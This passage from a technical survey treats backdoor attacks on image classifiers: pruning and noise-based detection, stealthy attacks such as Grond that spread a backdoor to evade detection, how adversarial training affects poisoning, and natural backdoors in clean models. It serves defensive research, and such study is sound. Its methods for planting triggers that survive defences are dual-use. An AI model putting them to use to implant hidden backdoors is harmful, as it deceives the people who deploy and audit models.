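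Later tests found a weaker effect. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* includes both pruning methods in a comparison on CIFAR-10. Two of its attacks need introducing: Narcissus is a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, and Adap-Blend uses only part of the Blend picture during training to make poisoned images harder to tell apart. These are the attack success rates after pruning:

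| Attack | No defence | Neuron pruning | Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Input-Aware | 97.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| BPP | 99.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 67.7% | 99.6% |

The BadNets result of 49.0% is far above the 6.4% that Zheng and colleagues report at the same 5% poisoning rate, so differences in training must affect the result. After Lipschitz pruning, the WaNet trigger still worked on 99.8% of images in a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Narcissus and Adap-Blend largely survived the pruning on CIFAR-10, although neither attack was designed to be hard to detect in the weights.

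Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared the bounds of clean and backdoored ResNet-18 networks directly. They recorded the largest value in each network. DFBA, in this table, is an attack that edits the weights to build a path through a single channel in each layer:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
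| Clean | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 6.22 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 6.52 | 4.27 | 7.05 |
| BPP | 9.42 | 8.76 | 7.90 | 8.82 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 18.7 |

BPP and DFBA stand out from the clean network on every dataset. BadNets and Blend are close to it and sometimes below it, and with only one clean network per dataset, a gap of half a point could easily be chance. A defender therefore can't recognise a backdoored network by its largest value alone. This is consistent with the successful pruning of Blend, because pruning needs only an outlier within some layer, and the largest value in the whole network may belong to an ordinary channel in another layer.

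The size of a filter's weights is also an imperfect sign of a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that most backdoor filters have larger weights than clean filters that matter equally for ordinary accuracy, because detecting the trigger adds to their weights. But some advanced attacks produced backdoor filters with small weights, which looked like filters the network doesn't need.

### Detecting backdoors with neuron noise

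In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the same perturbation as Wu and Wang to decide whether a network has a backdoor. They found that the perturbation alone gave results that varied widely from one search to the next, probably because each search started from random values, so they added a second step to strengthen the backdoor's effect.

Let $g(x)$ be the features just before the last layer $f_L$. BAN learns a mask $m$ over these features by solving

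$$\min_m\; L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda|m|.$$

The mask $m$ should keep the features that classify clean images well and leave out those that classify them badly. BAN then perturbs the neurons, passes only the left-out features to the last layer, and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class. The mask sharply reduced accuracy under noise in backdoored networks but had almost no effect on it in clean ones.

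The penalty $\lambda|m|$ stops the mask from keeping every feature and leaving none for the second term. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, lacked this penalty and recognised only 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of 20 Blend networks. With the penalty added, it recognised 18 of the BadNets networks and all 20 Blend networks.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, covering three architectures and five attacks, and on 60 clean ones. BAN detected 290 of the backdoored networks and flagged none of the clean ones. This is much broader evidence than Wu and Wang's three networks, although it doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the mask. The two papers also describe clean networks differently. Xu and colleagues write that noise on ordinary neurons spreads errors evenly over the classes, whereas Wu and Wang's clean network favoured the cat class.

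When BAN flags a network, Xu and colleagues fine-tune its weights to classify clean images correctly both with and without adversarial neuron noise. On ResNet-18, this reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 99.3% to 2.2%, compared with 38.8% after plain fine-tuning. However, Abad and colleagues could still reach the target class with other perturbations.

### Backdoors without sensitive neurons

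All these methods assume that ordinary training concentrates the backdoor in a few prominent neurons. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested twelve existing attacks against pruning and fine-tuning defences on CIFAR-10, and each attack failed against at least one defence. Many were designed to hide the trigger from people or to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, but they still left unusual neurons.

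An attacker who controls training can avoid this by spreading the backdoor over many neurons so that none stands out. The paper's own attack, Grond, does so with little effect on accuracy. Its trigger still worked on most images after either kind of pruning, and adding the same training step to most of the older attacks made them harder to remove too.

High sensitivity is therefore a common by-product of how networks learn backdoors, but a backdoor can work without it. A strong reaction to neuron noise is good evidence of a backdoor, but a weak one does little to show that a network is clean, especially if the network's supplier could have trained it to pass the test.

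An attack that suppresses one sign of a backdoor can leave others. Tajalli and colleagues found that Grond's largest Lipschitz bound on CIFAR-10 was 3.60, well below the clean network's 6.09. A defender who looked for unusually low values as well as high ones might notice it. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the values were 4.33 and 4.19, too close to tell apart.

Tajalli and colleagues also measured how clearly the features of triggered and clean images separate, on a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap) to 1 (they are far apart). On CIFAR-10, Grond scored 0.44, close to Blend's 0.47 and BadNets' 0.51. Grond's backdoor was hard to find in the weights, but triggered images still produced different features from clean ones. A defender could use that difference only after the model had received triggered images.

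## How adversarial training changes the learning of a backdoor

A defender who wants a network to resist PGD usually trains it on adversarial examples. If an attacker has poisoned the data, this training also changes how well the network learns the backdoor. Reported success rates for backdoor attacks after adversarial training range from near zero to 100%, depending largely on whether the perturbations used in training can damage the trigger.

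Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the loss most on each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. In practice, for each batch, the training program holds the weights fixed while it runs a few steps of PGD on the images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels.

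Adversarial training also perturbs the poisoned images. If a picture of a cat has a white patch and the label "airplane", PGD changes the picture to make the model less likely to predict "airplane", which means weakening the patch if the perturbation budget allows. If the patch survives, it may be one of the few features left in the image that reliably predict the label.

### A reported trade-off

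Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same poisoned data. They used a clean-label attack with a small patch in the bottom right corner. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training examples, but one ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so there at least it must mean 5% of the target class. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training first and adversarial training second:

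| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% / 98.8% | 0% / 93.4% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 79.3% | 0% / 48.9% | 64.1% / 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% / 55.5% | 0.1% / 18.4% | 3.9% / 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised the ASR when they varied the perturbation budget or the number of PGD steps, bounded the perturbation's L2 norm instead of its L∞ norm, or doubled the number of filters in the network. Training with single-step FGSM raised it less, to 18.8% on ImageNet.

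They also tried interval bound propagation, which trains for guaranteed correctness on every perturbation within the budget instead of using PGD to find the worst one. It computes, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on each neuron's output over all these perturbations, and trains the network to be correct even at the worst combination of limits. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the ASR from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was already 99.9% with ordinary training, so they cut the poisoning rate to 0.5%. At that rate, interval bound propagation raised the ASR from 81.8% to 100%.

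Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the features that each network uses. Adversarial training discourages the network from using non-robust features, but a bright patch is a robust feature, and the attacker has tied it to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the image also contains ordinary features of that class. Suppose one of these changes colour values by 4/255 and the patch changes them by 200/255. A perturbation of 8/255 can reverse the ordinary feature but leaves at least 192/255 of the patch, so the patch becomes more useful relative to the image's other features. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction, support this account, since the adversarially trained network relied more on shapes that people would recognise.

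### Whether robustness is the cause

The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, questioned this framing. In the meta-reviewer's reading, the experiments show that robust networks use different features and therefore learn triggers that are consistent with the class. This claim is narrower than a general conflict between two kinds of robustness, because it doesn't cover triggers that a robust network would ignore.

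Some of Weng and colleagues' own results fit the narrower claim better. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth the network's internal activations raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%. On MNIST, adding these layers to adversarial training lowered the ASR from 67.2% to 20.8%, but lowered robust accuracy only from 93.4% to 90.6%.

The same question arises for their tests of backdoor defences. Two of these filter the training data using a network's activations. Spectral signatures removes the images that deviate most from the rest of their class, and activation clustering splits the class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. A third defence, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs likely triggers from the trained network and fine-tunes it to ignore them. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 before and after each defence:

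| Defence and trigger | Dirty labels, ordinary training | Clean labels, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, patch | 100% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.1% |
| Activation clustering, patch | 100% → 0.7% | 99.9% → 97.5% |
| Neural Cleanse, patch | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| Neural Cleanse, complex watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes filtering fail and unlearning work better. But the settings they compare differ in both the labels and the training. Clean-label poisoned images belong to the target class, so they might escape a filter even with ordinary training. The improvement in unlearning is more plausibly due to adversarial training, because robust networks have cleaner gradients, which help reconstruct a trigger. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the training would require a test with clean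 labels and ordinary training.

### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, replied that the outcome depends on the perturbation used in training. Besides the usual changes to colour values, they used spatial perturbations, which move pixels to slightly different positions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and compared adversarial perturbations with random ones that cost about as much accuracy:

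| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | adversarial, spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | random, spatial | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | adversarial, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Swapping the two methods makes them much less effective. Spatial training left the Blend trigger with an attack success rate of about 80%, and colour-value training with a budget of 12/255 left the checkerboard trigger at 100%.

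A possible reason is that small changes to pixel values weaken a checkerboard trigger much less than a Blend trigger. On a black-and-white checkerboard, a perturbation of 8/255 can darken the white squares to 247 and lighten the black ones to 8, which leaves 94% of the contrast. Moving the pixels, however, can scramble the pattern. Blend at a ratio of 10% shifts a colour value by 8 steps if it differs from the overlaid picture by 80, and a perturbation of 4/255 can undo half of that shift across the whole image at once.

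In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues found that adversarial training with small spatial perturbations was enough to defend against clean-label patches. Dirty-label patches required larger perturbations, and even those failed when the poisoning rate reached 10%. Among whole-image triggers, spatial and colour perturbations each worked against WaNet, while SIG required a colour budget of 12/255, at which clean accuracy was about 78%.

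A defender doesn't know the trigger, so the preprint's composite training combines the two kinds of perturbation, first moving the pixels and then changing their values. In tests, this cut the average ASR over seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 5.5% on CIFAR-100. But clean accuracy also fell sharply, from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

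Gao and colleagues also tried to design poisoned images that would survive adversarial training, but the attack success rate stayed below 3%. This is only weak evidence that adversarial training protects against backdoors, because they limited the attack to small, hard-to-see changes to the training images and tested it only against colour-value adversarial training at 8/255, which a plain visible patch can already defeat.

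*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the attack simulated in ordinary adversarial training with a poisoning attack. The method randomly splits each batch into "poisons" and "targets". It briefly runs an attack that alters the poisons so that training on them would make the network misclassify the targets, then trains the network on both groups with their original labels. The paper reports a better balance of protection and accuracy than ordinary adversarial training gives, but the defender has to choose which poisoning attack to simulate.

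### Defending against both attacks in one training run

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, kept the usual colour-value perturbations and removed the images that these cannot handle. Their method, A-ABL, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with five small gradient steps and a budget of 2/255, and discard the images whose loss stays low.
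3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD at 8/255.

The second stage relies on the same observation as Yin and colleagues' step counting, that some triggers hold an image in the target class even under attack. The threshold adapts to the data, so the defender needs neither clean images nor the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had poisoned 10% of the images, or half of the target class in the case of CLB, a clean-label attack with a patch:

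| Backdoor | Poisoned share after filtering | ASR, adversarial training alone | ASR, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 100% | 1.3% |
| TrojanNN | 0.06% | 100% | 1.4% |
| CLB | 0% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 10.0% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 10.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 11.5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

The filter caught nearly all the images with visible local triggers but almost none with faint whole-image triggers, which adversarial training suppressed. Neither stage is enough alone. With ordinary training, the 0.32% of Input-Aware images that remained after filtering still produced an attack success rate of 99.9%.

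Yin and colleagues found that WaNet images were harder to push out of the target class than clean ones, but the filter here did not separate the two. Both results can hold if WaNet images need more attack steps than clean ones but still change class within a perturbation of 2/255.

A-ABL averaged 82.9% clean accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy, about the same as adversarial training alone. Four training-time defences aimed only at backdoors kept 88% to 91% of clean accuracy, but each left at least one backdoor with an ASR above 55%. When WaNet's poisoning rate was 20%, A-ABL's clean accuracy fell to 72.2%, with an ASR of 14.3%. At that rate the attacker had altered 60% of the data, counting WaNet's extra randomly warped images.

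### What theory says about the trade-off

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analysed dirty-label attacks whose trigger lies within the set of perturbations used in training. They proved that, with enough data, a learner who can minimise the adversarial loss will either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the data as corrupted because the loss stays too high.

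Adversarial training favours ignoring a backdoor trigger when the attack simulated during training can add that trigger to clean images. Suppose 10% of the images are poisoned and the clean ones are spread evenly over ten classes. A classifier that ignores the trigger gets the poisoned 10% wrong. One that responds to it gets those right, but the simulated attack can then cause errors on 81% of the data by adding the trigger to every clean image outside the target class. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports results consistent with this explanation. As the share of poisoned images increased, the error on the training set rose from 2% to 33%, while the attack success rate never exceeded 5%, compared with 100% at every poisoning rate under ordinary training.

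The theorem does not cover a patch that the perturbations cannot produce, so it is consistent with the 100% success of BadNets. Manoj and Blum also proved that filtering out enough poisoned images and learning a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems. A-ABL illustrates one direction of this equivalence, because poisoned Blend images kept a high loss throughout its adversarial training, so a defender could have used the loss to find them.

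Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, considered backdoors that a model's owner plants as a watermark, to prove ownership later. They proved that every learning task allows at least one of three things:

- a watermark that an opponent with limited computing power can neither detect nor remove;
- a defence that answers adversarial inputs correctly or flags them;
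- a transferable attack, whose inputs look like ordinary data but fool every model that a defender with limited computing power could train.

The theorem's "at least one" allows a watermark and a defence to exist together. Both exist for some specially constructed tasks, though the watermark holds only against opponents with little computing power. Backdoors and adversarial defences therefore do not always conflict. But the theorem concerns triggers that resemble ordinary data and defences that may refuse an input, so it does not show how PGD training affects a white-patch trigger.

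### Shortcuts that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training can also produce something like a backdoor from clean data. To save time, some defenders replace PGD with a single FGSM step, and partway through training the network may suddenly lose its robustness to every other attack. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 ended up 76.6% accurate under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

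They argue that the FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to each true class, and that the network learns to predict the label from this pattern instead of from the image. When they added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from its class's average, the collapse did not occur, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0%. This supports their account, although unlike an implanted backdoor, the shortcut leads to the correct class and was not chosen by an attacker.

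### When adversarial training helps or harms

Adversarial training helps against a backdoor when its perturbations can substantially damage the trigger. It does most harm when the trigger survives them and the model would have learned it only weakly under ordinary training. In Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training raised the ASR of a one-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%, and that of the standard patch at a 1% poisoning rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. When 10% of the images carry a dirty-label patch, ordinary training already gives an ASR near 100%, so adversarial training may fail to lower it but can hardly raise it.

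Adversarial training seems to suppress dirty-label patches more easily when the poisoning rate is low. Zhao and Wressnegger found that PGD training could suppress even BadNets when few images carried the patch. Weng and colleagues' result at a 1% poisoning rate shows that this does not extend to clean-label attacks. A likely reason is that a dirty-label patch has to outweigh the visible shape of a cat or a truck, while a clean-label patch appears on training images that already match their label.

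The effect of a larger perturbation budget is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that raising it to 16/255 brought the ASR of a clean-label patch close to zero, with clean accuracy at about 70%, and wrote that the earlier study by Weng and colleagues had ignored the budget. But that study's supplement did test 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and reported an ASR of 100% with 62.8% clean accuracy. The two studies used different networks and triggers. Erasure of the patch cannot explain the drop that Gao and colleagues found, because a checkerboard still keeps 87% of its contrast at 16/255.

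Grond, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, is an exception to the pattern for faint triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that adversarial training greatly increased robust accuracy on three architectures but did not lower Grond's ASR. Either the trigger is larger than the perturbations allowed in training, or PGD failed to find it and the reported robust accuracy overstates the model's robustness.

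## Adversarial examples as naturally occurring backdoors

Fast adversarial training can teach a network a trigger-like shortcut even when nobody has tampered with the data. Ordinary training on clean data leaves similar weaknesses. For many clean networks, anyone with the weights can compute a single pattern that changes the network's answer on most images, much as a trigger does. Some researchers conclude that backdoors and adversarial examples are the same kind of weakness with different origins.

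### One pattern for most images

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation $v$ that works on nearly all of them. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $\xi$ the budget, $v$ has to satisfy

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\xi,\qquad P\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Their algorithm starts from $v=0$ and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image with $v$ added keeps its original class, the algorithm finds the smallest additional change that moves it across a class boundary, adds that change to $v$, and brings $v$ back within the budget. It stops once adding $v$ changes the predicted class of enough of the images.

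With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, this method produced perturbations that changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's prediction on more than 30% of unseen images. Perturbations also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed the predictions of five other networks on 54% to 74% of images.

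The algorithm does not target a particular class, but the network assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant labels". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space. Edraki and colleagues gave a similar explanation for all-to-one backdoors, so a clean network may have classes similar to a backdoor's target classes, even though nobody chose them.

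An adversarial patch is closer still to a trigger, because its maker chooses the class. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch $p$ to solve

$$\max_p\;\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or change of size $t$, and $\hat y$ is the chosen class. Averaging over many images and positions produces a patch that works in almost any scene. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on a table beside a banana, VGG16's prediction changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective. They think that classifiers learn to classify a picture by its most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous than any real object.

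The patch has to be fairly large to work reliably on a network its maker has not seen. In a phone app that was not used to make it, the patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A BadNets trigger can work while covering less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, because the network was trained to respond to it.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why clean training might leave such weaknesses. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

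$$\mathbb E[y f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by slightly perturbing the input. Standard training rewards any useful feature, so the network learns non-robust ones too.

They tested this by training on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original data.
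2. Pick a random new class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Give the image the new class as its label.
4. Train a second network on these images, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a person, the second network's training images look mislabelled, with cats labelled "truck" and ships labelled "frog". The network still reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10% and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, the new label depended on the true class, so all the cats might be labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then get ordinary images wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the two experiments gave accuracies of 87.9% and 64.4%.

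The second network could only have learned this from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class and help predict it.

This training set resembles a dirty-label attack with a poisoning rate of 100%. If each new class were marked with a square of a different colour instead of a perturbation, the network would learn the colours and then score about 10% on ordinary images, which have no squares. A trigger is an artificial predictive feature: in the white-square attack on CIFAR-10, all 5,000 training images with the square have the label "airplane", compared with 11% of the other 45,000. The square predicts the label very well in the poisoned data but is useless for classifying real photographs, whereas the non-robust features in this experiment are useful for both.

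Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a second network could not learn to classify ordinary images. Those examples also did not transfer between models, which fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer when models have learned the same non-robust features.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training and are more like a backdoor pattern than like real features of the objects. They trained models on Tiny-ImageNet images reduced to either robust or non-robust features, and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on natural images. With ordinary labelled training, robust features gave 88% of the natural-image accuracy and non-robust features gave 65%. When a diffusion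 model learned from the images without labels, and a simple classifier then used what it had learned, the figures were 86% and 14%.

### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an alternative explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. Normally only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, pushing each of them by 0.1 adds $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$ to the target's activation, although each push contributes only 0.01.

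In small toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found indirect signs of less superposition in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. Nobody can yet vary superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first suggested the link but expressed uncertainty about how far it applies in practice.

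Both explanations are consistent with the relabelling experiment, since the second network would also learn something from interfering combinations of useful features. But they have different implications for backdoors. If superposition is the main cause, a typical adversarial perturbation exploits many unrelated features at once, while poisoning trains the network to respond to one consistent signal.

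### Searching clean models for backdoors

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 clean, downloaded models for natural backdoors of the same kinds as those created by 20 known attacks. The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code.

For each kind of attack, they wrote a general formula for the changes its trigger can make and adjusted the formula's parameters by gradient descent. With $g_\theta$ for the trigger transformation and $y_t$ for the target class, the search minimises

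$$\mathbb E_x\Big[L\big(f(g_\theta(x)),y_t\big)+\lambda k\Big(\frac{\Phi(h(g_\theta(x)),h(x))}{\beta}\Big)^b\Big].$$

The first term rewards classification as the target. The second penalises large changes. Here $h$ converts the image to the form in which the method measures the change, $\Phi$ is the size of the change and $\beta$ is the limit. The constants $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ set the strength and steepness of the penalty. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the implanted trigger of the same kind. The search used 100 images for most kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet.

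It found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built to find implanted backdoors, found at most 65, all of them patches. These are the success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Kind of trigger | What the search could change | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | one small area | 88.3% |
| Dynamic | a small area that varies by image | 83.6% |
| Input-Aware | a few pixels that vary by image | 57.7% |
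| Composite | half of the image | 99.95% |
| WaNet | the whole image, slightly, in place of a warp | 31.5% |
| Invisible (like SSBA) | the whole image, slightly, in place of hidden text | 95.5% |
| Blend | a faint overlay | 86.4% |
| Reflection | a faint overlay like a reflection in glass | 79.7% |
| SIG | faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Filter | the look of a photo filter | 68.0% |
| DFST | the style, such as sunrise colours | 89.8% |

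Tao and colleagues conclude that most of the 20 kinds of backdoor have natural counterparts and that WaNet does not. The averages make clean models look somewhat weaker than they are, because each model's figure is the attack's highest success rate over five or six target classes, and the test images include those already in the target class. Excluding those images would lower WaNet's 31.5% to about 24%. The 99.95% for composite triggers means little, because replacing half of a picture with part of another object could change a person's answer too.

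Natural triggers also resemble implanted ones less closely than their names imply. The search for a natural "invisible" trigger requires only a small change to the whole image that has the same effect, not hidden text. Natural triggers therefore share a size limit and a general form with implanted ones, but not necessarily a mechanism.

The patches are harder to dismiss. In a clean VGG16 network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to one class. The implanted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Other natural triggers change an image's frequencies and look like raindrops or ripples. These triggers, of a kind that none of the 20 attacks used, had an average success rate of 89.4% on 20 models.

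The hand-made patches in Sun and colleagues' study rarely fooled clean classifiers. Tao, Wang and colleagues instead optimised each patch directly over many images. Poisoning makes a working patch easy to find, but a stronger search like theirs can also find one in a clean model.

A natural trigger can also be a change of colour. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network layer to alter an image's internal features before turning them back into a picture. A clean ImageNet classifier assigned 96% of the altered validation images of fish to a bird class. The fish were still recognisable, but the pictures' colour tones had shifted towards those in the bird photographs. The classifier had probably learned to use those tones as evidence for the bird.

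The training data seem to be the main source of these weaknesses. Tao, Wang and colleagues generated natural triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers worked on more than 70% of images, although one that changed the image's style worked on only about half of the images in three of the networks. Changing the batch size or other training settings weakened the triggers but did not remove them.

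### What triggers and natural patterns share

Both kinds of pattern can be reused on many images and can lead to a fixed class. They differ in other ways:

| | Implanted trigger | Natural trigger or universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | an attacker creates the weakness | the weakness is a side effect of training |
| Secrecy | the attacker knows the trigger from the start | nobody knows the pattern until someone searches |
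| Who can find it | others may find it or an alternative | anyone with the weights and some images, and sometimes without the weights |
| Size | the attacker chooses, down to one pixel | depends on the model and the search |
| Success rate | often above 95% | varies widely by model and kind of pattern |
| Transfer | to models trained on the same poisoned data | often to other clean models for the same task |

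Size doesn't reliably distinguish implanted triggers from natural ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored an ImageNet model with a single-pixel trigger, which is far smaller than any adversarial patch that works across scenes. But the natural patch in VGG16 was a fifth the size of an implanted one.

Implanted and natural triggers differ more clearly in whether they transfer to clean models. An implanted trigger should fail on a clean model, and the formal definition of a backdoor requires this through the condition $\theta(x^*)=y$. A natural trigger works on a clean model by definition, so it cannot meet that condition. Tao, Wang and colleagues omit the condition from their definition, which requires only that the model is accurate, that one transformation causes the chosen error on most inputs, and that people would still classify the altered input correctly. Whether a natural backdoor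 counts as a backdoor therefore depends partly on the definition.

### The case for one phenomenon

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors "weaker versions" of universal perturbations. Both make a model misclassify almost any input, but a backdoor attacker has to tamper with the model first. In their view, both also add to the input a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class. The backdoor attacker puts this feature in the model instead of finding one already there.

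Tao, Wang and colleagues compare backdoors to security flaws in software. A programmer may plant a flaw or leave one by mistake, and an intruder can use either. This is a strong argument for someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, because if a small sticker makes a clean traffic-sign classifier miss stop signs, the classifier is unsafe even though no one tampered with its training.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no fundamental difference between a planted trigger and an ordinary feature. An attacker can use a rare feature already in the training images as a trigger, and may not need to change any data. In ImageNet, for example, a tennis ball is a natural trigger.

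### The case for two

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples on the grounds that one trigger works on any input and any poisoned model. This separates triggers from ordinary PGD perturbations, but much less clearly from universal perturbations and adversarial patches, which also work across inputs and often across models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives stronger reasons to distinguish backdoors from natural adversarial examples. Its backdoors need a secret key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example. A malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers used in training, even if the buyer can verify that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The input change needed to activate it can also be much smaller. For an input with $d$ dimensions,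 this change grows roughly as $d^\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples. At $d=3{,}072$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, these expressions equal about 2 and 55, though they describe growth rates rather than actual pixel changes. These differences hold for specially constructed backdoors, and no secret key protects a white-patch trigger learned from poisoned data.

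An attacker can also implant a backdoor that does more than make the model predict the wrong class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model that counts faces in a photograph but identifies particular people when the trigger is present. Other researchers have made adversarial examples that switch a clean model to a different task, but those perturbations cover almost 90% of the image.

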